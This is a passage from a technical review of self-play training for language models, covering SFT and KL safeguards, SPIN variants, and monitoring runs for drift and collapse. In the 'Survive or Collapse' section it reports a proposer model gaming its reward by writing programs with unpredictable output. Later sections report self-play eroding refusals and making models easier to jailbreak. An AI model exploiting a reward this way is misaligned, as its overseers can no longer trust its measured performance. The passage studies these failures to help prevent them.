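An SFT loss can also help keep the probability of good responses from falling in systems that learn from pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), SPIN and the paired training in SPC all reward a gap between a good and a bad response, and this gap can grow while both probabilities fall.

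Suppose the model can give a good response, a bad one or some third response that isn't in the data. The pairwise loss is −ln σ(g), where σ is the logistic function and g is how much the log probability of the good response has risen relative to that of the bad one. The last column is for the pairwise loss plus an SFT loss on the good response, with α = 0.1.

| | Good | Bad | Third response | Pairwise loss | With SFT loss |
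|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Outcome A | 90% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Outcome B | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 0.01 | 0.24 |

In both outcomes the good response is 100 times as likely as the bad one, so the pairwise loss is the same. But in outcome B the model gives the good response much less often than before and mostly gives a response that nobody has judged. The SFT loss differs between the two outcomes because it depends on the good response's own probability.

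Training can reach something like outcome B because good and bad responses often share most of their words. Suppose the model has two weights, and the gradient of the log probability is (2, 1) for the good response and (3, 0) for the bad one. The pairwise update moves the weights in the direction of the difference, (−1, 1). For a small step, the good response's log probability changes in proportion to 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, and the bad one's in proportion to 3 × (−1) = −3. Both responses become less likely, while the gap between their log probabilities widens in proportion to 2.

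An SFT loss on the good response, with weight α, adds α × (2, 1) to the update. The changes become −1 + 5α for the good response and −3 + 6α for the bad one. If α is below 0.2, the good response still loses probability. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the good response gains probability and the bad one loses it. Above 0.5, both gain probability.

In self-play, the dataset's responses and the model's own responses can both become less likely while the gap between them grows. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) observed this in a SPIN run. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports a related mismatch between reward and likelihood. SPIN rewards a response for becoming more likely than it was in the previous round, so a dataset response can earn a higher reward than the model's own response and still be the less likely of the two. The paper found this in nearly half the samples.

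### The 2024 argument about over-optimisation

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) made a theoretical case for the SFT loss in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. They studied models trained on a fixed set of human preferences, where a learned reward can be badly wrong about responses that the data barely covers. Their method looks for a policy that does well against a pessimistic reward model, which gives the policy the lowest reward possible while still fitting the preferences reasonably well.

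Under mild conditions, the order of the two optimisations doesn't matter, and the problem reduces to minimising the DPO loss plus an SFT loss. The supervised examples can be the preferred responses in the data or responses from the initial model. If the data covers a good policy well enough, the method's shortfall against that policy shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

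Liu and colleagues also explain why adjusting DPO's built-in KL weight isn't enough. It makes the update for each pair longer or shorter but doesn't change its direction. In the example with two weights, the update stays on the line through (−1, 1), so the good response becomes less likely at any KL weight. Adding the SFT loss changes the direction. In experiments on two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr chat models, the added loss made the preferred responses' probability fall much less and improved results on two chat benchmarks.

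This argument applies to DPO and similar losses, which build the KL penalty into the comparison. SPAG uses a separate KL term, whose gradient can change the direction of the update. The theory also concerns errors in a learned reward, whereas a program scores Taboo. Rare lucky wins in stored games cause a similar problem, so the argument is relevant to merged self-play but doesn't guarantee the same result there.

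The SFT loss can also reduce the variety of a model's responses. In an example from Liu and colleagues with three possible responses and one recorded preference, their method ends with all the probability on the preferred response. That is right if the response really is the best, but a generator that should plant many kinds of error would lose that variety.

Later work tried other remedies for poorly covered responses. Huang and colleagues' chi-squared penalty restricts rare responses without supervised examples. Several groups working on self-play changed the pairwise loss itself.

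### SPACE and T-SPIN

Wang and colleagues replaced SPIN's comparison with two separate judgements. SPACE treats each response as something to classify as either real, meaning from the dataset, or generated by the model. With equal numbers of each, its loss is

L = −ln σ(r(y)) − ln σ(−r(y′))

Here y is the dataset's response, y′ is the model's own, and r is the log of the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability in the previous round. The first term falls only when the dataset's response becomes more likely, so lowering both probabilities now increases that term. The push to raise the dataset's response and the push to lower the model's own each start with a strength of 0.5 and weaken as they take effect. The first drops to 0.09 once the dataset's response is ten times as likely as in the previous round, and the second does so once the model's own is a tenth as likely.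 An ordinary SFT loss keeps the same weight on every example during training. In the first round of a SPACE run, the probability of the dataset's responses rose.

T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, keeps the comparison but adds a third response, generated by the original model before self-play. Training makes the dataset's response more likely than the latest model's, and the latest model's more likely than the original's. The comparison with the original model gives a clear signal even when the latest responses are nearly as good as the dataset's. T-SPIN also stops using the previous round's model as a reference and compares log probabilities directly, so a response with a higher reward is always more likely.

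T-SPIN doesn't strictly prevent probabilities from falling, because its loss stays the same if the log probabilities of all three responses fall by the same amount. It also trains the model to move away from the original model's responses, whereas Self-RedTeam trains the model to keep giving them. T-SPIN's anchor therefore suits a weak starting model with a better dataset to imitate, but would be a poor way to preserve a capable chat model.

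The experiments used 50,000 dataset responses in each round. The table shows average scores over ten benchmarks. The SPACE and T-SPIN scores come from different sets of benchmarks, so they aren't comparable with each other.

| Round | Mistral-7B: SPIN | Mistral-7B: SPACE | Zephyr-7B: SPIN | Zephyr-7B: T-SPIN without y₀ | Zephyr-7B: T-SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48.42 | 48.42 | 38.56 | 38.56 | 38.56 |
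| 1 | 48.51 | 50.18 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 |
| 2 | 47.82 | 51.48 | 39.84 | 39.45 | 42.56 |
| 3 | 49.33 | 51.83 | 41.14 | 41.63 | 42.79 |
| 4 | 48.61 | 52.03 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 43.23 |
| 5 | 48.57 | 52.43 | 40.62 | 41.79 | 43.47 |

SPIN peaked in round three on both models, while SPACE and T-SPIN improved until the end. Without the original model's responses, T-SPIN scored 1.68 points lower by round five, so those responses account for more than half of its lead over SPIN. GSM8K and IFEval contribute almost 90% of T-SPIN's total improvement. Zephyr started at only 2.8% on IFEval, so much of what it learned may have been how to follow instructions in the required form.

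Both papers explain SPIN's instability by saying that its loss becomes constant once the model's responses match the dataset's, so any policy is optimal. This is true if the two responses in a pair are the same text. But a model can match the dataset's overall distribution and still give a different response to most prompts. In that case, SPIN's logistic loss is convex, and moving away from the current model raises it on average. The instability is more likely to come from noise, because when neither response in a pair is reliably better, a model that trains on one sampled pair per prompt can easily fit random differences in the sample.

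### Self-play as imitation

The newest analysis, *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shows that SPIN is a form of adversarial imitation learning, an older field in which a reward model learns to tell an expert's behaviour from a learner's and the learner tries to earn that model's reward. In SPIN, one language model is both the reward model and the learner. Its reward for a response is β times the log of the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one.

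Nothing limits the size of that reward, so training can keep increasing the gap by making the model's old responses ever less likely. Li and colleagues replace SPIN's loss with a squared error based on chi-squared divergence. This gives the reward a fixed target of +1/c for the dataset's responses and −1/c for the model's own, where c is a setting. A further penalty discourages large changes from the previous round. With β = 0.1 and a target of 0.2, the squared error is smallest when a dataset response has become e², or about 7.4, times as likely, and it grows if training goes further.

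After K rounds, the distance from equilibrium is provably at most proportional to R²/√K, where R is the largest possible reward. Halving the reward limit therefore improves the bound as much as playing 16 times as many rounds. As in fictitious play, the guarantee applies only to the average of the policies from all rounds. It also assumes that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly.

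Their method, SPIF, was more stable in practice. SPIN's gradient norm started near 10,000 and collapsed to about 0.0001, while SPIF's mostly stayed between 10 and 100. The table gives averages calculated from the published scores on four benchmarks after three rounds, with five random seeds:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 |
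| SFT only | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
| SPACE | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 |
| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

SPACE still beat SPIN, but by less than a point, compared with almost four points in SPACE's own Mistral tests. These four benchmarks don't include GSM8K or IFEval, where SPACE had gained a lot. SPIN barely differed from ordinary supervised training on the same dataset. Any self-play method that also uses trusted examples therefore needs an SFT run as a control.

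Imitation also limits these remedies. At best, SPIN or SPACE produces a model that reproduces the dataset. Li and colleagues point out that a model's own response is sometimes as good as the dataset's or better, in which case the comparison trains the model to prefer a response that is no better than its own. An SFT loss in a competitive game has the same problem once the model plays better than its examples. The game reward can still improve the model beyond them, but only if α is low enough.

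### Debate training with merged rounds

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) combined merged rounds, a fixed reference and an SFT loss. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model argued for different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted. In each of two rounds, the model wrote alternative speeches for the same position, and the judge's confidence determined which was better.

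Each round added 7,512 pairs of speeches. For the second round, Arnesen and colleagues merged the pairs from both rounds and trained again from the supervised checkpoint, much as SPC does. They used a DPO-style loss with a KL weight of 0.5 and an SFT loss on the better speech in each pair, with α = 0.005. The final model beat its supervised starting point in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points.

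Arnesen and colleagues chose α after a brief search but give no results for other values and no run without the SFT loss. Their study shows that the combination can work over two rounds, but not that the SFT loss was necessary. The better speech in a pair may have lost its debate, so the SFT loss doesn't add trusted examples. To preserve general ability, they relied on the supervised stage before self-play, where they mixed 1,716 Alpaca examples with 2,574 debate speeches. They don't report testing whether the model kept that ability.

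The loss as printed adds α times the probability of the better speech, so minimising it would make that speech less likely. It is clear from the text that the term is meant to make the speech more likely, and the usual form is −α times the log probability.

In that form, an SFT term with an α of 0.005 can add more to the loss than the pairwise term but have a much smaller gradient. For a speech of 200 tokens with an average loss of 1 nat per token, the SFT term adds 200 × 0.005 = 1.0 to the loss if the code sums over tokens, compared with 0.69 from the pairwise term at the start of training. But if one speech raises the judge's confidence by 20 percentage points more than the other, the pairwise term's initial gradient with respect to the better speech's log probability has a magnitude of 0.15, compared with 0.005 for the SFT term. If the code averages over tokens instead, the SFT gradient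 is 200 times smaller.

The weights in different papers are therefore not comparable, because SPAG's 0.5, SPC's 0.15 and the debate study's 0.005 multiply different losses on different examples. A developer who copies one of these numbers may get a much stronger or weaker effect than the original paper did.

### Choosing α

No published self-play study reports how results over several rounds depend on α. The following procedure would find a reasonable value at moderate cost:

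1. Choose examples from the tasks that need protection and set some aside for testing. Train once on the examples alone. If that lowers scores on general tasks, replace the examples before adjusting their weight.
2. At the starting checkpoint, compute the gradients of the game loss and the SFT loss separately. Average each over many batches before measuring its size, because noise can dominate the gradient of a single batch.
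3. Pick values of α that make the SFT gradient about 10%, 30% and 100% as large as the game gradient. If the game gradient has a size of 2.0 and the SFT gradient 0.8, those values are 0.25, 0.75 and 2.5. The percentages are only a starting range, since no experiment has established the best one.
4. Check the angle between the two gradients. If they point in nearly opposite directions, a higher α will mostly cancel what the model learns from the game. Examples from different prompts may work better.
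5. Train with each value and with α = 0, keeping the games and the KL penalty the same. For paired data, record the log probability of the good responses as well as the gap.
6. Test every model against the same opponents, on the protected tasks and on general tasks that neither loss covers. Include open-ended chat and instruction following, because Self-RedTeam's damage appeared there and not on MMLU.
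7. Continue the two best settings for at least three rounds and measure the gradients again at the start of each. As the model learns the game, the game gradient may shrink while the SFT gradient doesn't, so the same α can become much stronger in later rounds.

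## Checking a run for drift and collapse

Three rounds of testing may be too few to choose a safeguard's weight, because a decline can start later. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the self-play system R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In R-Zero, a questioner writes maths problems and a solver learns to answer them, using its most common answer as the label. Accuracy on held-out problems rose to 42.99% in round four, then fell to 28.93% by round 15.

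No single measure would catch every kind of failure, so a developer needs several after each round:

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against frozen past opponents | Progress, forgetting and cycling | Tricks that beat every opponent in the pool |
| Task accuracy judged outside the game | Whether game skill carries over to the real task | Damage to other abilities |
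| General benchmarks, including chat and safety | Lost abilities | A steep fall in one subject, hidden by an average |
| Response length and diversity | Empty, repetitive or narrow responses | Varied responses that are wrong |
| KL from the original model | How far the model has moved | Whether the move helped |

KL needs to be measured separately on game prompts and general prompts, using new responses from the current model. The spread of the probability ratios for each stored round should be recorded in the same log.

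### How a steady 50% win rate can mislead

In this example with invented numbers, an attacker and a defender each have a skill rating that starts at zero. The attacker wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is its rating and d is the defender's. Each round of training raises both ratings by 1 in run A and lowers both by 1 in run B.

| Round | Both runs: current attacker v current defender | Run A: current attacker v original defender | Run B: current attacker v original defender |
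|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 12% |

The current players split their games evenly in both runs, so only the games against a frozen opponent distinguish progress from decline.

*SPIRAL* (2025) shows that a model can improve while its self-play win rate stays flat. Self-play on three small games, including a simple form of poker, raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, while its win rate against a copy from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50.9% and 52.3%. A model can also learn to beat a fixed opponent by learning that opponent's weaknesses. A model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but improved less on the reasoning tests.

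A single rating for each player works only in a game that *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) calls *transitive*, where the difference between two players' ratings determines how they do against each other. Rock-paper-scissors has no such ratings. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, notes that a player can do well against recent opponents and still lose to an older style.

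A test pool should therefore contain several kinds of opponent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes agents that exploit imitation-trained players but do worse against others. Its tests placed each new agent in a fixed population of earlier agents and drew seven players at random for each of 1,000 games.

With two roles, a developer can also play every saved attacker against every saved defender. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) uses a similar grid of results to look for forgetting and cycles. The original model and five later checkpoints give 36 pairings. At 200 games each, that is 7,200 games, far fewer than the 50,000 SPAG played in every round. Only 11 of those pairings are new after the fifth round.

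With 200 games and a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin is about 7 points for one result and 10 for the difference between two. Narrowing the margin on one result to 3 points takes about 1,070 games. A pool of opponents also becomes less useful as the model gets much stronger than they are. In the invented game, raising a player's rating from 3 to 4 above its opponent's lifts its win rate only from 95% to 98%. Adding newer opponents while keeping the old ones solves this.

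### Signals that give no warning

During the 15 rounds of R-Zero, Wang and colleagues also tracked the variance of the rewards, the model's entropy and two measures of varied wording. All four fluctuated without signalling the decline. Eight sampled solutions to each of 500 problems gave a clearer picture:

| Round | Accuracy on one attempt | Problems with a correct answer in eight attempts | Distinct correct methods per problem |
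|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.30% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 42.99% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.28% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.93% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The number of correct methods fell slightly in round four, while accuracy was still rising. That drop is too small to be a reliable warning, but by round eight all three measures had clearly fallen. The standard loss that Wang and colleagues describe includes a KL penalty that uses the previous round's model as its reference, but this evidently didn't prevent the decline.

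They propose an earlier signal. After each round, they train a small model on that round's questions and answers and test how well it predicts the next round's. If ℓ is the average negative log-likelihood per token under the small model, the *learnable information gain* is

C_t = ℓ(round t) − ℓ(round t − 1)

A C_t value near zero suggests that the new round adds little. Across six self-training methods, C_t fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold raised average final accuracy from 39.01% to 46.32%, within 0.83 points of the best checkpoint chosen in hindsight.

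This signal measures novelty, not quality. A round of gibberish would have a high C_t because gibberish is hard to predict. Merging rounds lowers the signal. If a merged set draws equally on t rounds, only 1/t of it is new, and its C_t is 1/t of what the newest games alone would give. By round five, C_t could fall low enough to trigger the alarm just because four fifths of the data is old. A developer should therefore compare only the new games with the earlier ones.

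Response length is a crude signal, but it can reveal a sudden collapse. When *SPIRAL* used one reward baseline for both roles, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 100 updates. If the first player wins 70% of games, with rewards of +1 and −1, its average reward is +0.4 and its opponent's is −0.4. Training with a shared baseline of zero then discourages the second player's responses on average, even when they are as good as the position allows. Using a separate baseline for each role kept the length stable.

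### When the training data gets worse

R-Zero's decline comes partly from flawed questions. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds and used GPT-5.6-Sol to check them for missing conditions, contradictions and ambiguity. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%.

R-Zero's own filter made the problem worse. It keeps questions on which 30% to 80% of the solver's answers agree, treating that range as a sign of moderate difficulty. But answers also disagree when a question is missing a condition, and only 27.64% of the questions that passed the filter in round five were valid. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) reports the same problem. The accuracy of its training questions fell from 68.5% to 43.6% despite a consensus filter, and the system's benchmark scores peaked by round six of eight.

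Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions do harm by training one model on 766 valid and 507 invalid questions, and another on the same valid questions plus repaired versions of the invalid ones. The model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.91 on seven maths benchmarks. The model trained on the original set averaged 46.54, barely above the base model's 46.17.

Repetition was also hard to detect from wording. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but by round five three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of the filtered questions. The wording measure had split the most common type into 22 clusters. For a game like SPC's, counting the kinds of planted error would be more informative than counting different phrases.

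Li and colleagues then taught the solver to reject invalid questions and used a frozen copy of the base model to detect repeated ones. Their system scored 51.92 after ten rounds, against 34.60 for R-Zero. Removing the validity feedback led to a late collapse, and removing the repetition check caused a milder decline. The solver first learned to judge validity from GPT-5.6-Sol's labels, and a tenth of its training data in each round came from that labelled set, so the improvement depended on information from outside the self-play loop.

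### Separating the data filter from the reward

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested filters and rewards separately. One 4-billion-parameter Qwen model both proposes and solves the tasks. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input. As solver, it predicts what the program will print. A filter runs each program twice and admits the task only if both runs finish and print the same output. The solver trains on a mixture of recent and older tasks from a pool of up to 16,384, so the setup is closer to merged-round training than most online experiments are.

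The solver's reward is either *grounded* or based on *self-consistency*. The grounded reward is 1 if an answer matches the program's true output and 0 otherwise. The self-consistency reward is the share of the solver's 16 answers that agree with the answer being scored. The proposer's reward is higher when the solver fails, judged against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed.

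Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a 15-operator artificial language whose programs always produce a single definite integer. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems. The model started at about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language.

| Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Python: filter on | Python: filter off | Artificial: filter on | Artificial: filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
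| True output | True output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| True output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |
| Claimed output | True output | – | 0.6% | – | 58% |

The model improved under every reward Pu and colleagues tested when the filter was on, but every Python run collapsed when it was off. They conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. The second claim is too broad, because in the artificial language, which itself rules out ambiguous tasks, a solver with a grounded reward stayed near its starting level without the filter.

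In Python, the proposer could exploit its reward by writing programs whose output changes from run to run. It earns 0.5 for an ordinary program that the solver predicts correctly half the time, but close to 1 for a program that prints an unpredictable number, because the solver almost always fails. Rejecting such programs before training helps, but rewarding the solver correctly doesn't, because the solver can't learn to predict their output.

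The agreement reward can also rise while accuracy falls. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are "7" and four are "9", and the true output is 9. The wrong answers score 0.75 each and the right ones 0.25. The average reward is 0.625 and the accuracy is only 0.25, a gap of 0.375. If training brings all 16 answers to "7", the reward reaches 1, accuracy falls to zero and the gap becomes 1. All the answers then score the same, so the reward no longer pushes the solver to change. In the unfiltered Python runs, the gap rose to about 1 within roughly 200 steps.

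### Why access to true answers sped up the collapse

Without the filter, the Python solver trained on agreement collapsed faster when the proposer had access to true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that such a proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, where a solver can most easily settle on one answer. Since the solver is rewarded only for agreement, it reaches a false consensus sooner.

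Another possible explanation is the rewards. A proposer scored using true outputs gets the most reward from tasks on which the solver is confidently wrong. The agreement reward then makes the solver more confident in those mistakes. A proposer scored using its own claimed outputs is worse at finding them because some of its claims are also wrong.

Neither explanation is complete. With the filter on, a run with the same pair of rewards reached 67%, even though every admitted task was clean and the proposer still earned more for true failures. In the artificial language, the solver also finished lower with the *ungrounded* proposer, at 18% rather than 38%. The faster collapse in Python is a reason not to assume that true answers in one role will protect the other, but its cause is still uncertain.

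### A slightly leaky filter

In the strictness experiment, Pu and colleagues accepted failed Python programs with probability ε. Both roles used ungrounded rewards. "Mixed accuracy" in the table includes easier problems and other kinds of task, and it started at about 31%.

| ε | Accuracy on the trained task | Mixed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.4% | 61.9% |
| 0.05 | 66.8% | – |
| 0.20 | 65.1% | – |
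| 0.40 | 0.4% | 32.9% |
| 0.70 | – | 30.5% |

Training measures worsened at a much lower leak rate than validation accuracy did. At ε = 0.05, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training data rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while validation accuracy barely changed. At ε = 0.40, accuracy on the trained task was almost zero, but the mixed score was still slightly above its starting value, so an average over many benchmarks would have hidden the collapse.

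This ordering comes from separate runs with different filters, so it doesn't prove that the training gap would give advance warning within a single run. In another test, Pu and colleagues followed one run over time, using the strict filter for 150 steps and then setting ε to 0.05. The run kept pace with the strict one until step 400, but by step 450 it had fallen to 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the strict run. Oddly, setting ε to 0.05 from the start had done almost no damage. Without error bars, it's hard to know whether the late change or chance caused the drop.

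The share of bad tasks in the training data depends on how many proposals are bad, as well as on the leak rate ε, the fraction of bad proposals that the filter admits. With ε = 0.05, about 5% of the admitted tasks are bad if half of all proposals are bad, and 31% are bad if 90% of proposals are. A developer should therefore audit the games that enter training instead of relying on the filter's nominal error rate.

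A drawback of strict filtering is that fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool late in training. With grounded rewards, the model learned quickly from new problems for about 160 steps, improved more slowly on old ones until about step 440, and then stalled. Loosening the filter didn't help, so Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks or changing the curriculum.

In a two-player game, a filter can remove an example from one role's training data and keep it for the other. SPC, for example, excludes harmless "errors" from the critic's data but uses them as losing examples for the generator.

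### What the safeguards can't repair

Every run in *Survive or Collapse* used the same KL penalty, with the K3 estimator in the loss and β = 0.01, and none had an SFT term. This weak penalty didn't prevent collapse, but the experiments don't show whether a stronger one or an SFT loss would have delayed it.

Suppose a solver gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, and is rewarded for agreement. The wrong answer earns 0.6 on average and the right one 0.4, against an overall average of 0.52, so their advantages are +0.08 and −0.12. A KL penalty towards the starting model can keep the split near 60/40, but it can't put the right answer ahead. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves a related result for a simplified model of training on one problem. Exploration that treats all answers alike preserves their order, so it can keep a correct minority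 answer available but can't make it the majority.

An SFT example with the right answer could reverse the order, because it adds information that the reward lacks. This would affect only that problem and others the model treats similarly. General chat examples wouldn't correct a wrong label in the game, and neither safeguard removes a bad game from the data.

The KL penalty can also weaken relative to the reward just as the model collapses. GRPO divides reward advantages by their standard deviation but usually leaves the KL term in the loss unscaled. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers earn the reward but only about 0.1 when 99% do, so the reward term becomes about five times as strong relative to the penalty. Hwang and Hwang describe this effect, which earlier work had identified. Pu and colleagues also scaled the advantages but not the KL term. Subtracting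 the penalty from the reward before the division keeps the two in proportion.

### Safety after self-play

A model can improve at its task while becoming less safe. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small instruction-following models for 500 steps with two self-training methods, one of which uses a proposer and a solver. With the other method, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama, while capability scores rose. The objectives printed in the paper have no KL penalty, so the results don't show how well an ordinary one would have preserved refusals.

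Liu and colleagues instead identified internal features that affect refusals, less than 2% of the total, and applied a KL penalty only to those. Refusals stayed above 95%, with capability gains similar to those of unrestricted training. The right strength for this penalty is unclear, because the paper lists a weight of 0.1 in one passage and 0.8 in another, and in its test of different weights, refusals were only about 90% at a weight of 0.5. Strong penalties also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

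Training on correct answers doesn't necessarily protect safety either. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a Qwen coding model after self-play with Absolute Zero, a proposer-solver method, and found that 63.5% of its responses were safe. The rate was only 52.25% when the starting model instead had supervised training on the correct solutions from that run. Examples from winning games are therefore a poor substitute for trusted safety examples. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) also found that models became easier to jailbreak and less truthful over repeated rounds without outside correction. A safety check should cover refusals, disguised harmful requests, truthfulness and harmless requests that look dangerous.

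### Self-play when trusted data is scarce

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a November 2026 position paper by Yu, Mou and colleagues, considers what to do when there are few trusted examples. In a small experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model improved from 37.1 to 40.3 over three rounds of self-training, and a 7-billion-parameter one improved from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought little gain or a decline, which Yu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating in the models' own labels.

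Yu and colleagues also expect old tasks to lose value as the solver improves. They propose regularly reassessing stored examples and retiring those on which the model has little uncertainty. But they point out that a model can be certain of a wrong answer, so this rule needs an outside accuracy check. Otherwise a developer could retire the examples that would correct the model's worst mistakes.

Another proposal is to rescore a random sample from a batch and withhold the whole batch if the scores change too much. In merged games where the reward depends on who is playing, the new score should come from the current opponent. If an outside model does the scoring, written criteria help. On 150 examples designed to exploit a judge's preference for length, formatting or tone, nine judges averaged between 36% and 54% accuracy without criteria and between 64% and 84% with them. Yu and colleagues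 didn't test whether withholding batches or reassessing old examples prevents collapse.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies separates the effects of merged games, the KL penalty and the SFT loss. An experiment that nobody has run would separate them by comparing eight versions of the training, one for each combination of merged or latest-round data, with or without the KL penalty, and with or without the SFT loss.

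SPC is a natural test case. Each version starts from the same supervised checkpoints, generates 10,000 new games per round and trains on 10,000 games. A latest-round version trains on all the new games. A merged version draws equally from every round so far, so in round five it takes 2,000 games from each. All versions make the same number of updates, continue from their latest checkpoints and handle probability ratios in the same way. Restarting from the supervised checkpoints each round would put the latest-round versions at a disadvantage, because they would have to learn everything from one round's games.

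The KL penalty should use a fixed reference, and a short pilot should set the penalty's weight. The SFT loss should use the starting model's responses to general prompts. Training should run for at least five rounds. The merged and latest-round data are identical in round one, so the versions that use them can share a run for that round. This reduces training from 40 rounds to 36 per random seed, or 180 for five seeds.

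The outcomes to choose before training are critic accuracy on human-labelled steps, general ability and the number of collapsed runs. If repeated runs of one version differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, five seeds per version give a standard error of about 0.3 points for the average effect of merging, KL or SFT. The estimate of how much more KL matters with merged data is less precise, with a standard error of about 0.6 points.

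| Result by round five | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Merging does harm only when KL is off | Old games push the model too far, and the penalty limits the damage |
| Merging does harm with or without the safeguards | Old rewards no longer apply, or the model sees too few new games |
| Merging helps against old opponents and on outside tasks | Old games prevent forgetting |
| General ability falls without SFT, even with KL on | The game-prompt penalty doesn't protect other abilities |
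| Removing either safeguard is harmless, but removing both causes collapse | Each can do the other's job |
| KL lowers scores and prevents no collapse | The penalty is unnecessary at that weight |
| Every version declines as audited data gets worse | The reward or filter is at fault |

If merging does harm in every combination, two extra runs could narrow the cause. One would train on the same small number of new games and no old ones. The other would keep the old planted errors but have the current critic answer them again.

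### When to stop, go back or discard a round

Wang and colleagues tested their information-gain stopping rule on self-training methods, but not on merged adversarial games. The other rules here are advice:

1. **Set the thresholds before training.** Evaluate the starting checkpoint several times to measure the noise. On 500 problems with accuracy near 45%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a one-point fall means little.
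2. **Pause immediately for a breakdown.** Invalid numerical values, near-empty responses or a sudden rise in repetition justify stopping in the middle of a round. A rising KL alone calls for more tests.
3. **Go back after a confirmed decline.** If outside accuracy or a safety score falls beyond its threshold, repeat the test with new problems. If the fall persists, return to the last checkpoint that passed. RSPO's later decline is a reason to save every round's checkpoint.
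4. **Audit new games before merging them.** Check at least 200 by a method the players can't influence. Ten bad games in 200 suggest a true rate of roughly 3% to 9%. If the rate exceeds the limit, repair the filter and generate the round again.
5. **Remove a bad round from both the data and the weights.** Deleting its games doesn't undo what the model learned from them, so restore the checkpoint from before that training. SPC's fall to 72.0% after one merge shows why each new round needs a trial before it becomes permanent.
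6. **Test the repair.** If adding trusted data seems promising, try several amounts from the same checkpoint. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) used this design for recovery experiments, with real data making up 0.5%, 2% or 10% of the mixture.
7. **Keep a final test set untouched.** Choosing the best of many checkpoints favours lucky scores, so use one set of problems to choose the checkpoint and another to report its accuracy.
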